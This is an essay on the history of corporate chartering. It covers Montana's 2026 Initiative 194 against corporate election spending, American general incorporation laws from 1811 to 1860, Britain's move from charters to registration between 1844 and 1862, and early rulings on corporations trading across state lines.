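Montana voters recently used the state's power over charters to try to keep corporate money out of elections. In *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects corporations' independent spending on elections. A Montana group, the Transparent Election Initiative, proposed to get around the decision by changing corporations' powers. Supporters explained on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2025) that the group's first draft would have revoked all the powers the state had granted corporations, then granted back only those they needed for business.

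That draft never reached the ballot. In January 2026 Montana's Supreme Court upheld its rejection because the draft asked voters to decide two things at once. A voter might want to limit corporations' political spending without touching their other powers, the Daily Inter Lake (2026) reported. Within days the group filed a new version, which became Initiative 194.

I-194 bars corporations and similar bodies that do business in Montana from spending money on candidates, parties or ballot measures. According to Ballotpedia, a violator would forfeit all its privileges to do business in the state. Business groups tried to stop the initiative before the vote, but the state's Supreme Court unanimously dismissed their case (Drew, 2026, *Montana Supreme Court dismisses constitutionality challenge to ‘The Montana Plan’ initiative*).

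Voters approved I-194 on 3 November 2026 by 65% to 34%. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a court blocks it. In *After win at the ballot box, The Montana Plan draws legal challenge*, Mabie (2026) reports that several non-profit groups and the state Republican Party's central committee sued in federal court on election night, 18 minutes before the Associated Press called the result.

The attorney general, Austin Knudsen, then declined to defend the law because he believes it violates the First Amendment. He will still enforce it until a court rules, according to XL Country 100.7's *Should Montana's Attorney General Defend Laws Voters Approve?* (2026). By 20 November, the group behind the initiative had asked the court to let it defend the law instead (O'Brien, *With AG out, group steps up to defend Mont. ban*, 2026).

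Hawaii's governor signed a similar law, Act 11, in May 2026, and it takes effect in July 2027. It also faces two federal lawsuits. As of 13 November, *Act 11 lawsuit tracker* (Wing, 2026), a page from a group that supports the law, listed no ruling in either.

Opponents of these laws argue that a state can't escape the First Amendment by calling speech a corporate power. The Montana complaint describes I-194 as a ban on an organisation's speech, and *Hawaii's end run around ‘Citizens United’ faces a First Amendment roadblock* (Reason, 2026) makes the same objection to Hawaii's law. In *Citizens United*, the majority wrote that a state cannot make corporations give up First Amendment rights in return for the advantages of the corporate form. Two years later the Supreme Court applied that decision to strike down an older Montana ban on corporate political spending.

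Tom Moore of the Center for American Progress, whose work helped inspire the initiative, replies that corporations have only the powers that states give them. He told reporters that no court has ever held that a state must give a corporation the power to spend money on politics. On this view, *Citizens United* bars laws that restrict a corporation's use of that power, but does not stop a state from withholding the power itself. Bloomberg Government's *Dark Money Critics Wield Corporate Law Against Citizens United* quotes a commentator, Greenwood, who thinks that even the present Supreme Court would hesitate to let the First Amendment control corporate law.

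History supports Moore's argument, since states have withheld particular powers from corporations for more than two centuries, and a reservation clause lets a state take a power back. But I-194 withholds a power only when a corporation uses it to influence a vote, and Winger (2026) notes in *Federal Lawsuit Filed to Overturn Montana Initiative That Prohibits Corporations from Spending* that the initiative exempts news corporations. Both features make it look much more like a rule about speech than New York's old ban on banking did. Moore's argument is also weaker for companies chartered by other states, since Montana did not create them. The opponents therefore seem more likely to win under current precedent, although the Supreme Court has not ruled on this exact question.

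If I-194 survives, wealthy owners can still spend their own money on elections. Move to Amend, a group that supports the initiative, expects that some might give more to make up for what their companies can no longer spend.

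## The American general incorporation laws

Reservation clauses gave legislatures control over existing corporations, but a legislature that passed a general incorporation law gave up most of its control over which new ones were formed. The founders wrote a certificate that met the law's conditions and filed it with a state official. Once the official recorded it, they had a corporation, without a committee review or a vote in the legislature.

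Legislatures could still set limits under general laws, but the limits had to be the same for everyone. A legislature passing special acts might cap one cotton mill's capital at $50,000 and its neighbour's at $200,000. Under a general law both mills had the same cap, and an owner who wanted a higher one had to go back to the legislature.

### New York's manufacturing act of 1811

Trade restrictions before the War of 1812, beginning with the Embargo Act of 1807, cut Americans off from British manufactured goods. New York had chartered only three manufacturers before 1809, but Hilt counts 25 more in 1809 and 1810. On 22 March 1811 the legislature let manufacturers incorporate by filing a certificate. The legislature took most of the terms from its recent special charters.

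| Subject | Rule in the 1811 act |
|---|---|
| Industries | Woollen, cotton and linen goods; glass; iron, steel and ironmongery made from ore; sheet copper and lead, shot, and lead for paint |
| Founders | At least five people |
| Capital cap | $100,000 |
| Fixed term | Twenty years from filing |
| Management | No more than nine trustees, all of them shareholders and New York residents |
| Voting | One vote per share |
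| Property | Only what the company needed for the manufacturing named in its certificate |
| Liability | Shareholders answered for debts left at dissolution "to the extent of their respective shares" |

The certificate had to give the company's name, purpose, capital and number of shares, the trustees for the first year, and the town and county where it would operate, according to SNAC's archive catalogue entry *Incorporation certificates, 1811-1826*. The list of industries limited the whole act as a purpose clause limits a charter, so a brewer or a tanner still had to petition for a special act until the legislature added beer and leather to the list, along with clay, pins and salt.

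The liability rule caused the most trouble. In 1822 a judge said it freed shareholders from any responsibility beyond the amount they had subscribed. New York's courts eventually settled on double liability, under which shareholders could lose their investment and then have to pay the same amount again. Suppose a company sells 500 shares at $100 each, then fails with no assets and $80,000 in debts. Someone with ten shares has already lost $1,000 and owes the creditors up to $1,000 more. If every shareholder pays in full, the creditors recover $50,000 and lose $30,000.

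Seavoy (1972), in *Laws to Encourage Manufacturing*, places the act among several measures New York took to help its manufacturers in these years. The legislature first passed it for five years, let it lapse twice, and made it permanent in 1821.

### The privateering act of 1814

In October 1814 New York used the same method to help fight the war. It let investors form corporations to fit out privateers, which were private warships that the government licensed to capture enemy merchant ships.

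Fitting out a privateer cost about $40,000, and an estimated 73% of those commissioned in 1812 never made a profit. In *The Law and Economics of An Act to Encourage Privateering Associations*, the legal scholar Stephen Bainbridge (2025) argues that a corporation suited such risky ventures. He describes partnerships in Baltimore where one partner could turn trading ships into privateers while the other was abroad. In a corporation, a board made that decision. The act also used the same liability wording as the 1811 law, so people of moderate means could buy a few shares without risking everything they owned.

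Every company formed under the act would expire one year after the war ended. Bainbridge (2026), in *How the Business of Privateering Contributed to the Evolution of Corporate Law*, found no corporation formed under it. The war was almost over, the British blockade had tightened, and shipowners already knew how to run privateers as partnerships.

Bainbridge calls this the second general incorporation law in the United States, but Ohio had copied New York's manufacturing act in 1812. He argues more convincingly that, in the two New York laws, legislators opened incorporation to trades they wanted to encourage. If they had mainly wanted to save time or stop favouritism, they would have had no reason to leave out most businesses. The 1811 list consists largely of goods that Americans had been buying from Britain.

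New Jersey passed a similar manufacturing law in 1816, and Illinois in 1824. Neither these laws nor Ohio's lasted. New Jersey repealed its law after three years, and Hamill says nobody had used it. By 1833 New York was again the only state with a general law for manufacturers.

### Pennsylvania, Connecticut and New York's banks

Pennsylvania tried general incorporation again in 1836, but only for companies that made iron with coke or mineral coal. They needed at least $100,000 of capital, which was the most that New York allowed its manufacturers. The governor could also refuse a certificate if he doubted that the business was lawful or that the shareholders had really paid in the money.

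Connecticut's 1837 law went much further, covering manufacturing, mining and quarrying "or any other lawful business". Hilt found it was the first general law for manufacturers that neither listed the permitted industries nor limited how long a company could exist. But the law still capped companies' capital and required them to report annually to the state.

New York's free banking act of 1838 let anyone enter banking, the business in which special charters had caused the most corruption, but the state still regulated banks closely. A banking association needed at least $100,000 of capital, with no maximum. Before it could issue banknotes, it had to deposit government bonds or mortgages with the state comptroller, who then supplied the notes. If the association refused to exchange its notes for coin, the comptroller could sell the deposit and pay the noteholders.

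The state now required bankers to put up security instead of judging whether they deserved a charter. For example, a bank might deposit $100,000 of bonds with the state and issue $100,000 of notes. If it failed when the bonds were worth only $80,000, its noteholders could count on 80 cents on the dollar from the deposit.

### Constitutions that restricted special acts

A legislature that passed a general law could still grant its friends special charters on better terms. *Economic Crisis, General Laws, and the Mid-19th-Century Transformation of American Political Economy* (Lamoreaux and Wallis, 2020) argues that general laws significantly widened access to incorporation only when state constitutions also banned special charters.

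Such a ban changed how legislators spent their time. In the year before Indiana ratified its new constitution, its assembly passed 550 acts. About half helped particular local governments, and nearly 40% helped particular people or organisations. Pennsylvania's legislature passed 250 acts in its 1831–32 session, and at most twenty or so applied to everyone (Lamoreaux and Wallis 2016, *States, Not Nation*). The others included corporate charters, a divorce and an act that made a man's two sons legitimate.

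Indiana's constitution of 1851 banned special acts on a long list of subjects, including corporate charters, and required laws to be general and to apply uniformly throughout the state wherever possible. Lamoreaux and Wallis believe the second rule mattered as much as the first, because legislators could otherwise have kept doing favours in other ways. The second rule also made corporations easier to regulate. A legislature could no longer change the terms of one bank's charter without changing them for every bank. Businesses responded by lobbying together over the content of general laws.

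Other states acted slowly. By Hamill's count, Iowa was the first to ban special charters outright, in 1846, and only seven states had done so by 1859, 18 by 1875 and 34 by 1900. South Carolina passed a general law in 1869 but kept the power to grant special charters until 1970. Seven states, including New York, never banned them outright. New York's 1846 constitution required the legislature to use general laws but let it pass a special act when it judged that a general law would not serve the company's purpose.

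### What Hilt found in the laws

Hilt set out to find every state's first general incorporation law for manufacturers up to 1860. This was difficult because legislatures did not always call the new bodies corporations. Some laws referred to "joint stock companies", and others to "associations" or "private associations and partnerships". He searched the states' annual laws and legal codes for the names used in laws that historians already knew. When he found another law that used a different name, he added that name to the search.

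He found eight laws that were missing from Hamill's list. Some changed the dates considerably. Georgia, for example, had a general law in 1847, not 1876. By 1860, 27 states and territories had one. After 1811, about 20% of Americans lived in a state with a general law for manufacturers, nearly all of them New Yorkers. That share was about 30% in the mid-1840s and had passed 90% by 1860.

Hilt then compared what the 27 laws said in 1860. The table converts some of his percentages into numbers of laws.

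| Rule | New England (3 laws) | Mid-Atlantic (4) | Midwest and West (11) | South (9) | All (27) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed term | 0 | 4 | 10 | 6 | 20 |
| Company must have a president | 3 | 4 | 9 | 2 | 18 |
| Limits on the size of the board | 3 | 4 | 8 | 1 | 16 |
| Set system of shareholder voting | 2 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 16 |
| Some directors must live in the state | 1 | 4 | 7 | 1 | 13 |
| Minimum capital | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 10 |
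| No loans to shareholders | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| Company must start work within two years | 0 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| Exact list of industries | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

Hilt's regional figures imply that 74% of the laws set a fixed term. His text says 24%, which looks like a misprint. The average limit was 39.5 years. Capital caps were much less common, appearing in eleven laws. Purpose limits had loosened the most, since only three laws still listed the exact industries allowed. Only California and Minnesota made shareholders liable without limit for all of a company's debts, but thirteen states did so for money owed to employees.

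Hilt also counted the restrictions in each law. Pennsylvania, Illinois, Missouri and Tennessee had the most, with ten each, and Iowa and North Carolina had the fewest, with two each. He warns that this measure is crude because it gives a rule about having a president the same weight as a cap on capital.

Southern laws generally left companies freer to run themselves, but some restricted who could form one. Georgia limited its law to "free white citizens", though they could take in other associates. Maryland, a border state, barred free Black people from forming corporations. In Mississippi the governor could refuse any application, and judges had similar powers in Louisiana and Virginia. Hilt suggests that southern legislators worried less about what corporations did because they could keep people they did not trust from forming them. He checked whether less experience with corporations explained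 why these states' laws had so few rules on how to run a company, and found that it did not.

### States that did without a general law

Hilt also asked what distinguished the states that passed a general law by 1860 from those that did not. His model estimates how much each characteristic of a state changed the probability of having a law, with the others held constant. It covers 29 states and territories and mostly uses figures from 1840, before most of the laws existed.

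Larger states were more likely to pass a general incorporation law. In the fullest version of the model, doubling a state's area raised the probability by about 13 percentage points (0.186 × ln 2), while a position on the Atlantic coast lowered it by 48 points. Each additional percentage point of the population working in farming lowered it by 5 points, and each additional point working in commerce lowered it by 22. On average, only 0.7% of the population worked in commerce, so an additional point would more than double the average share. States with more newspapers per person were more likely to have a law. Population and slavery made no clear difference.

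These estimates are fragile because only five of the 29 states had no general law: Maine, New Hampshire, Rhode Island, Delaware and South Carolina. The model includes nine characteristics as well as the region, so it is hard to tell which of them mattered. All five were on the coast and four were small, so almost anything else they had in common could look like a cause.

By 1840 the states that never passed a general law before the Civil War had granted an average of 117 special business charters for every 100,000 people, compared with 52 in the other states. People in the first group had no right to incorporate, but they seem to have found it easy to get permission. Hilt thinks this made a general law less urgent, especially in a small state where the capital was close and businesspeople were more likely to know their legislators.

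This makes it much harder to describe the general laws as suddenly opening up incorporation. The share of the population living where a company could be formed by registration rose from 30% to 90% in about fifteen years, but people elsewhere could still get special charters. Someone in Rhode Island, when it had no general law, may have had better access to incorporation than a Black resident of Maryland, which had one. For many ordinary businesses, a general law probably replaced a favour that was fairly easy to get with a right that was cheaper and more certain.

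### Why legislatures changed the system

Hamill attributes the general laws that began in the 1830s to the Jacksonian Democrats, the followers of President Andrew Jackson. Most of them objected to privileges that only some people could get, but did not want to abolish corporations. Writers such as Theodore Sedgwick wanted to offer the corporate form to everyone. The historians Lamoreaux and Novak point out that people still worried that the rich would make better use of corporations than everyone else, which helps explain why the early laws contained so many restrictions.

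Party control of the legislatures supports this explanation only modestly. When states passed their general laws, Democrats had a majority in 67% of the upper houses and 57% of the lower houses, but they controlled both houses in only 48% of cases. The same hostility to privilege could produce opposite laws. Democrats controlled the legislatures of both Iowa and Wisconsin in the late 1840s. Iowa let even one person form a corporation and run it in almost any way. Wisconsin gave shareholders unlimited liability and one vote each, however many shares they owned, but dropped both rules in 1858.

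Hostility to privilege also does not explain the timing. After 1837 no state passed a general law for manufacturers until 1846, when the rush began. Lamoreaux and Wallis attribute the timing to the debt crisis of the early 1840s, in which eight states and one territory defaulted. Indiana, for example, had borrowed heavily to build a canal. To win votes for it, the promoters added smaller projects in other places until the bill was enormous. After the default, the delegates who wrote the new constitution concluded that trading favours had ruined the state's finances, and they banned many kinds of special acts.

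The story fits Indiana very well, and Michigan, which also defaulted, banned special charters in 1850. But Pennsylvania defaulted too and did not ban them until its 1873 constitution. Four of the seven states on Hamill's list before 1860 (Iowa, California, Minnesota and Oregon) were new states that put the ban in their first constitutions. None of them had defaulted in the early 1840s. They may have learned from other states' troubles, but Iowa had also had trouble with special charters itself. Hilt cites a 1904 article by Frank Horack, who wrote that Iowa's earlier experience with corporate charters had shown the "evils of special incorporation".

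Interest groups may explain some of the resistance. Hilt suggests that merchants, who borrowed on their personal credit, feared competing for loans with many new companies whose owners had limited liability. His finding about commerce fits this idea, but it rests on the same five states, and he offers no direct evidence that merchants campaigned against a general law. Hilt doubts that existing corporations caused the delay to keep out rivals, because they would then have tried to stop the special charters as well.

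Cohn (2010), in *The Political Economy of Corporate Charters*, attributes the laws to both the debt crisis and competition between states. In her account, the states that the crisis hit hardest opened incorporation first because voters demanded an end to corruption. Neighbouring states then followed because they feared that their businesses would move, and their own neighbours did the same.

Delaware and Rhode Island still had no general law in 1860, even though competition of this kind should have put the most pressure on small states next to large ones that had already adopted such laws. Hilt suggests this was because a small state could keep its businesses just as well by granting special charters freely. If he is right, competition made incorporation easier everywhere but slowed the adoption of general laws in some places.

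The best explanation for the laws changes over the period. Trade policy best explains those of 1811 and 1814, and disgust at the sale of charters best explains the 1838 banking act. From 1846, the debt crisis probably gave reformers in the older states their opportunity, while new states could copy an existing model.

### Effects on the number of companies

New York's 1811 act is the best place to look for an effect, because it operated for decades before most other states had anything similar. By 1818, 129 manufacturers had used it, or about 18 a year. But the state's register lists only 159 by 1826, so the pace had fallen to about four a year. It recovered to about nine a year from 1826 to 1848, bringing the total to 362.

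The law changed much less than these figures did. Between 1811 and 1815, war and trade restrictions kept British goods out, which protected the market for textile makers, who eventually formed 226 of the 362 companies. When the imports returned, many manufacturers went bankrupt. The boom had also started before the act, with the 25 special charters of 1809 and 1810. New England's legislatures granted 280 charters to manufacturing and mining companies between 1800 and 1817, all by special act, which shows that manufacturers could form companies in large numbers without a general law. Seavoy, however, thinks that the use of New York's act compares very favourably with the number of special charters that Massachusetts granted to manufacturers from 1800 to 1816.

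Comparing states with and without a general law is also difficult. Suppose a general law raises the number of new companies in one state from 50 a year to 80, while a state without such a law already grants 80 special charters a year. A researcher comparing the two states afterwards would find no difference and might conclude that the law had no effect. For this reason, Hilt warns that simple comparisons are likely to understate the effect.

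In his 2015 working paper, Hilt left open whether restrictive laws led to fewer, smaller or different corporations, because the data were not available. New York's history might help answer the question. The legislature added brewers, tanners and salt makers to the 1811 act at different times, so a researcher could check whether each trade formed more companies after it was added than trades that were still waiting. This comparison would remove the effects of war and peace that all the trades shared, although legislators may have added a trade because it was already growing.

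There is less evidence on investment. Lamoreaux and Wallis write that more credit became available when New York and Massachusetts opened up banking, and that both states' economies benefited significantly. But Massachusetts had already more than doubled its bank capital per person between 1815 and 1837 by granting special charters freely. Access to banking seems to have mattered more than whether it came through registration or a special act.

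Lamoreaux and Wallis (2023) make the broadest claim for general laws. In *Democracy, Capitalism, and Equality*, they argue that sixteen countries, all now wealthy democracies, prospered because they adopted rules that treated everyone alike, including rules about forming companies. Average income in the sixteen rose about 22-fold between 1820 and 2008, compared with 11-fold worldwide. But the sixteen were already among the richest countries in 1820, decades before most of them adopted such rules, and they differed from poorer countries in many other ways.

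## The British route from charter to registration

The American states opened incorporation one at a time, whereas in Britain a single legislature made most of the same changes between 1844 and 1862. Parliament first required companies to publish information about themselves, then added limited liability in 1855 and dropped most of the other conditions in 1856.

### Royal charters and private acts

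Before 1844 a British business could incorporate by royal charter or by private act of Parliament, the British counterpart of an American special act. The crown granted charters on its ministers' advice, in documents called letters patent. A private act had to pass both Houses. Its promoters paid parliamentary and legal fees, and rivals or landowners could oppose the bill in committee, so the cost and delay depended heavily on who objected. If the session ended before the bill passed, the promoters usually had to start again. Canal and railway companies had little choice but to seek a private act, because only Parliament could let them take land from unwilling owners.

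Companies also used private acts to escape limits in the general law. An Irish partnership law from George III's reign protected the members of firms with no more than £50,000 of joint stock. The City of Dublin Steam Packet Company had raised £225,200, so it asked Parliament for the same protection, according to UK Parliament's *City of Dublin Steam Packet Company Act 1833*.

The *Chartered Companies Act, 1837* let the Crown limit each member's liability to a fixed sum per share, but promoters still had to persuade officials that they deserved this protection.

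### The Bubble Act

In June 1720 Parliament banned companies with transferable shares unless they had a charter or an act of Parliament. The ban became known as the Bubble Act, after the boom and crash that year in the shares of the South Sea Company, which had taken over much of the government's debt. The act became law before the share price peaked. In a speech printed in Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, Robert Lowe, the minister who introduced the 1856 companies bill, mistakenly told the Commons that legislators had passed the act in the panic after the bubble burst.

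Harris (1994), in *The Bubble Act*, found direct evidence that the South Sea Company was involved in getting the act passed. He concludes that the act was special-interest legislation for the company, which was competing with many new ventures for investors' money. On this account, Parliament restricted the corporate form mainly to protect an existing corporation rather than investors.

Prosecutors hardly ever used the Bubble Act. Harris (1997), in *Political Economy, Interest Groups, Legal Institutions*, writes that for 105 years a charter or an act of Parliament was the only legal way to form a joint-stock company. Yet his earlier article found that the Bubble Act had limited legal and economic effects. Paul (2023), in the *Introduction* to a book that reassesses the act, finds this persuasive for England. Parliament repealed the act in 1825, during another boom in company shares.

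### Companies without charters

The ban had so little effect partly because lawyers could combine a partnership and a trust into something close to a corporation. The members signed a deed of settlement, which divided the capital into shares and set out the directors' powers. Trustees held the property for all the members, so nobody had to draw up a new conveyance when a share changed hands. Blackstone had explained that people needed corporations to avoid these repeated conveyances.

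A deed could not bind people who had not agreed to it. In law the business was still a partnership, so a creditor might have to sue hundreds of members by name, and each member was liable for all the debts. Insurers limited their members' liability by writing into their policies that customers could claim only against the company's funds. In 1855 a member of Parliament asked why a limited liability bill should exclude insurers if they were already "within the principle of limited liability" (Hansard). A cotton mill would have found it much harder to get every supplier to accept such a clause, and could not have used one to limit claims from people it had no contract with, such as a passer-by hurt by its cart.

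Parliament could therefore ration the corporate form without controlling who pooled their money. It controlled what private contracts could not supply, mainly the right to sue and be sued under a single name and protection against outsiders' claims. Withholding the single name also hurt people who dealt with unincorporated businesses. Lowe called a large partnership "a sort of legal monster" that the courts could not handle, and argued that incorporating it helped the public as much as its members.

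### Registration in 1844

In April 1844 William Gladstone, the president of the Board of Trade, proposed a law to register joint-stock companies, give them some of the privileges of corporations and prevent fraudulent ones (Hansard). A select committee on company frauds had reported that publishing the names of directors and shareholders would, it thought, have stopped every fraud it had found. It thought the only companies that could not be fixed were those based on faulty calculations.

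The Joint Stock Companies Act of 1844 made founders register twice, for £5 each time. They first gave their names and the company's purpose to get provisional registration. For complete registration, they then needed a deed that covered 49 required matters and was signed by at least a quarter of the shareholders, holding at least a quarter of the shares. Complete registration made the company a corporation, but its shareholders still had unlimited liability. Gladstone wanted no share transfers before complete registration, to prevent what he called fraudulent jobbing (Hansard).

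The bill had also required the registrar to check that a document was legal before putting the company's seal on it. According to Hansard, Gladstone softened this requirement because it came close to "a double government of the concern". The act therefore relied on publicity, and officials did not judge whether a business was sound.

By 1856 Lowe could describe many ways around the registration rules. Some companies registered provisionally and never completed registration. Others changed their purpose after registering. The Stock Exchange traded provisional shares freely despite the ban. Promoters paid sham shareholders a shilling or a pint of beer for their signatures. A company could also register with a small capital and increase it greatly immediately afterwards. Lowe thought this last practice showed the kind of control that restriction led to, because an official could stop it only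 by deciding how much capital each business should have.

Lowe wanted to repeal the act, so he chose its worst failures as examples. But the registrar had testified that the returns companies sent him were worthless, and a parliamentary committee on insurance had found that registration helped swindlers, who advertised their companies as if the government had approved them.

### A stricter law for banks

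Parliament passed the *Joint Stock Banks Act 1844* on the same day as the registration act. The banking act applied to new English banks with more than six partners, and it kept nearly everything that registration was replacing. Founders had to petition the crown for a charter, which lasted at most twenty years. The Board of Trade checked the petition, and the crown could still refuse it.

A bank needed at least £100,000 of capital, in shares of £100 or more. It could not open until investors had taken up all the shares and paid half their price. It had to publish its assets and liabilities every month and have its accounts audited every year. At least a quarter of its directors had to retire each year and stay off the board for a year. It could not buy its own shares or accept them as security for loans.

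Shareholders remained liable for all the bank's debts. A creditor who could not collect from the bank or its current shareholders had three years to pursue a former shareholder for debts the bank incurred while that person held shares.

### The argument over limited liability

In 1855 the government introduced a bill to change unlimited liability, although most members of a royal commission had recently favoured keeping it. In the Lords, Earl Grey objected to giving up the old principle that every partner is liable for all of a firm's debts. Several peers thought ministers were rushing the bill through because of the Crimean War. Earl Granville replied that wartime was exactly when Parliament should free commerce from restrictions.

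In the Commons, Bramley-Moore complained that a man could be bankrupt in one street and wealthy in another. Another opponent, quoted in Hansard's *Limited Liability Bill*, cited James Watt, who improved the steam engine. Watt lost his nerve and asked his partner, Matthew Boulton, to pay him an annuity and take on the risk. Boulton refused, and his energy made Watt's fortune. With limited liability, the speaker said, Watt would have ended up under "a few ignorant donkeys" who knew nothing about his work.

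The worry about shareholders who risk little and pay no attention was sensible, but the bill did not force anyone to give up a partner like Boulton. Bramley-Moore's objection was stronger because it was about the creditors who would go unpaid.

Lowe defended limited liability on the grounds of freedom of contract. If a company and its creditors agreed that only the company's money was at stake, he saw no reason for the state to interfere. He objected to calling limited liability a privilege, arguing that it looked like one only because the law had first forbidden it and then sold exceptions. He also thought that swindlers preferred unlimited companies, because they could borrow against the fortunes of everyone they had persuaded to join. An unlimited company was not necessarily safer, since its members might own less than £1,000 between them, while a limited company might have £1 million.

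Lowe's contract argument works for a bank that can ask about a company before lending to it, but not for the passer-by hit by the cart, who never agreed to anything. His point about swindlers covers only those who cheat creditors. A promoter can sell worthless shares more easily if buyers know they cannot lose more than the price.

### From the 1855 conditions to the 1856 act

The Limited Liability Act of August 1855 gave limited liability only to companies that met several conditions beyond those set in 1844. At least 25 shareholders had to sign the deed, hold three-quarters of the capital between them and pay in 20% of the price of their shares. In a company with £100,000 of capital, the signatories had to take at least £75,000 of shares and pay £15,000 immediately. No share could be smaller than £10.

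Parliament disagreed over the minimum of 25 members. One MP had wanted to admit companies with as few as six (Hansard), but the Lords insisted on 25. When the bill came back to the Commons on a Saturday in August, a critic called the Lords' amendment "fatal to one of the chief objects of the Bill". Another agreed but did not want to risk losing the whole bill (Hansard, *Commons Chamber*).

By 1 February 1856, 142 companies had applied under the act and only eight had obtained limited liability. Lowe blamed a commercial crisis that had kept many from paying up their capital. He also thought the rule on paid-up capital was badly designed. Two promoters could satisfy it by declaring that the money had been paid, and nobody had the power to check. An honest mining company might have to collect cash long before it could buy a mine, which tempted its directors to steal the money. He objected to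 a minimum share price because it shut out the poor, and said working people had written to him about starting a cotton mill with £1 shares.

The *Joint Stock Companies Act 1856* replaced both earlier laws. Seven people could now form a company for any lawful purpose by signing a memorandum of association and registering it. The memorandum gave the company's name, the part of the United Kingdom where it had its office, its objects, its capital and shares, and whether its members' liability was limited. The act came with model articles for running the company, which the founders could adopt, change or replace. Lowe said the state did not wish to force a constitution on companies, which he called "these little republics".

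| Condition | 1844 | 1855, for limited liability | 1856 | 1862 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | A quarter of shareholders, with a quarter of the shares | 25, with three-quarters of the capital | 7 | 7 |
| Registration | Provisional, then complete | Provisional, then complete | One step | One step |
| Payment before registering | None | 20% of signatories' shares | None | None |
| Liability | Unlimited | Limited | Founders chose | Founders chose |
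| Banks | Separate act | Excluded | Excluded | Included |
| Insurers | Included | Excluded | Excluded | Included |

The 1856 act set no cap on a company's capital and no limit on its life. The founders chose the capital figure, and if the company's rules allowed an increase, the company only had to notify the registrar within fifteen days. The objects clause was the one old limit that still had force. Riche later lost his suit against the Ashbury company because his contract fell outside its stated objects.

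The act replaced the other limits with rules that let outsiders know whom they were dealing with. A limited company had to put the word "Limited" at the end of its name and display the name outside every office. An officer who signed a bill of exchange that omitted the name faced a £50 fine and had to pay the bill if the company did not. Anyone could inspect the list of shareholders for a shilling and see how much each had paid on their shares.

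Parliament also required any firm with more than twenty partners to register unless it had a charter or private act. If the firm didn't comply, a creditor could sue any one partner for all its debts. The Bubble Act, by contrast, had banned people from forming such companies without permission.

Lowe left out banks and insurers with regret. Banks had their own act, and the insurance committee had asked for a separate law. Parliament let banks register in 1857 and allowed them limited liability in 1858, except for the notes they issued. The UK Parliament's *Companies Act, 1862* then brought banks, insurers and other companies under one law. It required new banking partnerships to register if they had more than ten members, compared with more than twenty in other trades.

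### What companies did with the new freedom

Companies registered quickly once the conditions were gone. In March 1859 Lord Donoughmore told the Lords that 1,988 companies, with a total capital of £75.4 million, had registered since limited liability became available in 1855. Their average capital was about £38,000, less than two-fifths of the minimum for a new bank in 1844. The capital was what the companies said they might raise, so investors had probably paid in far less.

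Some large failures followed. Overend, Gurney and Company, a private firm that lent to banks and merchants, was already in serious financial trouble when its partners sold it to the public as a limited company in 1865. It collapsed in May 1866. Investors had paid £15 on each £50 share, so the liquidators could still demand up to £35 more per share. The sale looked like the kind of fraud on shareholders that Lowe had overlooked in his argument, though a jury acquitted the directors.

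Unlimited liability did not prevent disasters either. The City of Glasgow Bank had it when it failed in 1878 after years of false accounts. The liquidators demanded £2,750 for every £100 of stock, which ruined most of the shareholders. The threat of such losses had apparently not made them watch the directors closely. These two cases cannot show which kind of company failed more often, but they make it unlikely that liability alone determined how well directors ran a company.

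The minimum of seven members soon became a formality. Lowe had opposed incorporation for one-man businesses because nobody would know whether the owner was acting personally or for the company. In 1892 a boot manufacturer, Aron Salomon, formed a company in which he held 20,001 of the 20,007 shares, and his wife and five children held one each. When it failed, the liquidator tried to make him pay its debts. The House of Lords ruled in 1896 that he did not have to, since seven people had signed and the act did not require each of them to have a substantial stake in the company.

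Researchers who have read companies' articles of association disagree about how well founders treated investors. *Private Contracting, Law and Finance* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2019) summarises a study of nearly 500 Victorian companies, which found that shareholders had substantial rights although the 1862 act guaranteed only very basic ones. Guinnane, Harris and Lamoreaux studied three samples from the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries in *Contractual Freedom and the Evolution of Corporate Control in Britain* (2014). They found that founders consistently, and increasingly, shifted power from shareholders to directors, and they suggest that investors accepted this in return for a chance of high profits.

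The later dates may explain part of the difference. Either way, a British company's founders set most of the rules that bound its directors, and they could make those rules as strict or as loose as investors would tolerate.

### Britain and the American states

British founders could not avoid Parliament's terms by getting a charter in another county, yet Parliament went from requiring a charter to allowing almost free registration in twelve years. In 1860 most of the American general laws in Hilt's study still set a fixed term and some capped capital, while Britain's did neither. Lowe dropped the old conditions because he thought they hampered honest companies and did not stop dishonest ones. The British case counts against treating Brandeis's race between states as the whole explanation for looser company law, though it may still be right for the states he described.

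A single legislature could also enforce an exception. A London banker in 1850 could not avoid the £100,000 minimum by registering elsewhere in England, and the rule lasted until Parliament dropped it.

The disclosure rules were weaker than Lowe had promised. He told the Commons that every company would have to file an annual balance sheet, but the act as passed left accounts to the model articles, which founders could reject. A supplier could pay a shilling to find out who owned a company and how much they had paid for their shares, but not whether the company had any money left. Parliament did not make public companies file a balance sheet until 1907.

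## When firms can choose where to incorporate

In the United States, a company's founders can incorporate under any state's law, wherever the business will operate. Courts make this possible by letting a corporation trade outside the state that chartered it and by applying that state's law to the relations among its shareholders, directors and officers, a rule known as the internal affairs doctrine. A state that limits its own corporations therefore also has to decide how to treat corporations chartered elsewhere, which its charters do not bind.

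### Trading outside the home state

In 1836 an agent of the Bank of Augusta, a Georgia corporation, bought a $6,000 bill of exchange (a written order to pay money) in Mobile, Alabama. The New York firm that had agreed to pay the bill failed to do so, and the bank sued Joseph Earle, who had endorsed it. Earle argued that a Georgia bank had no power to buy a bill in Alabama. Justice John McKinley agreed when he heard the case in the lower court. According to the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, supporters of states' rights praised his ruling, but it threatened trade between the states.

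The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Bank of Augusta v. Earle* (1839). Chief Justice Taney accepted that a corporation exists only under the law of its home state and "cannot migrate to another sovereignty". But people often make contracts through agents in places they never visit, and he saw no reason a corporation could not do the same. Both its charter and the host state had to allow the contract. Out of the courtesy that states owe each other's laws, courts would presume the host state's permission until that state refused it.

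Alabama had an obvious motive to keep out banks from other states, because it owned five of its own seven banks outright and two-fifths of the other two. Taney would not infer a ban from that motive. He wrote that Alabama might want to keep competitors out, or might welcome them in the hope that other states would welcome its banks. If Alabama wanted a ban, it had to pass one, as Pennsylvania did in 1810 when it barred foreign corporations from selling fire insurance.

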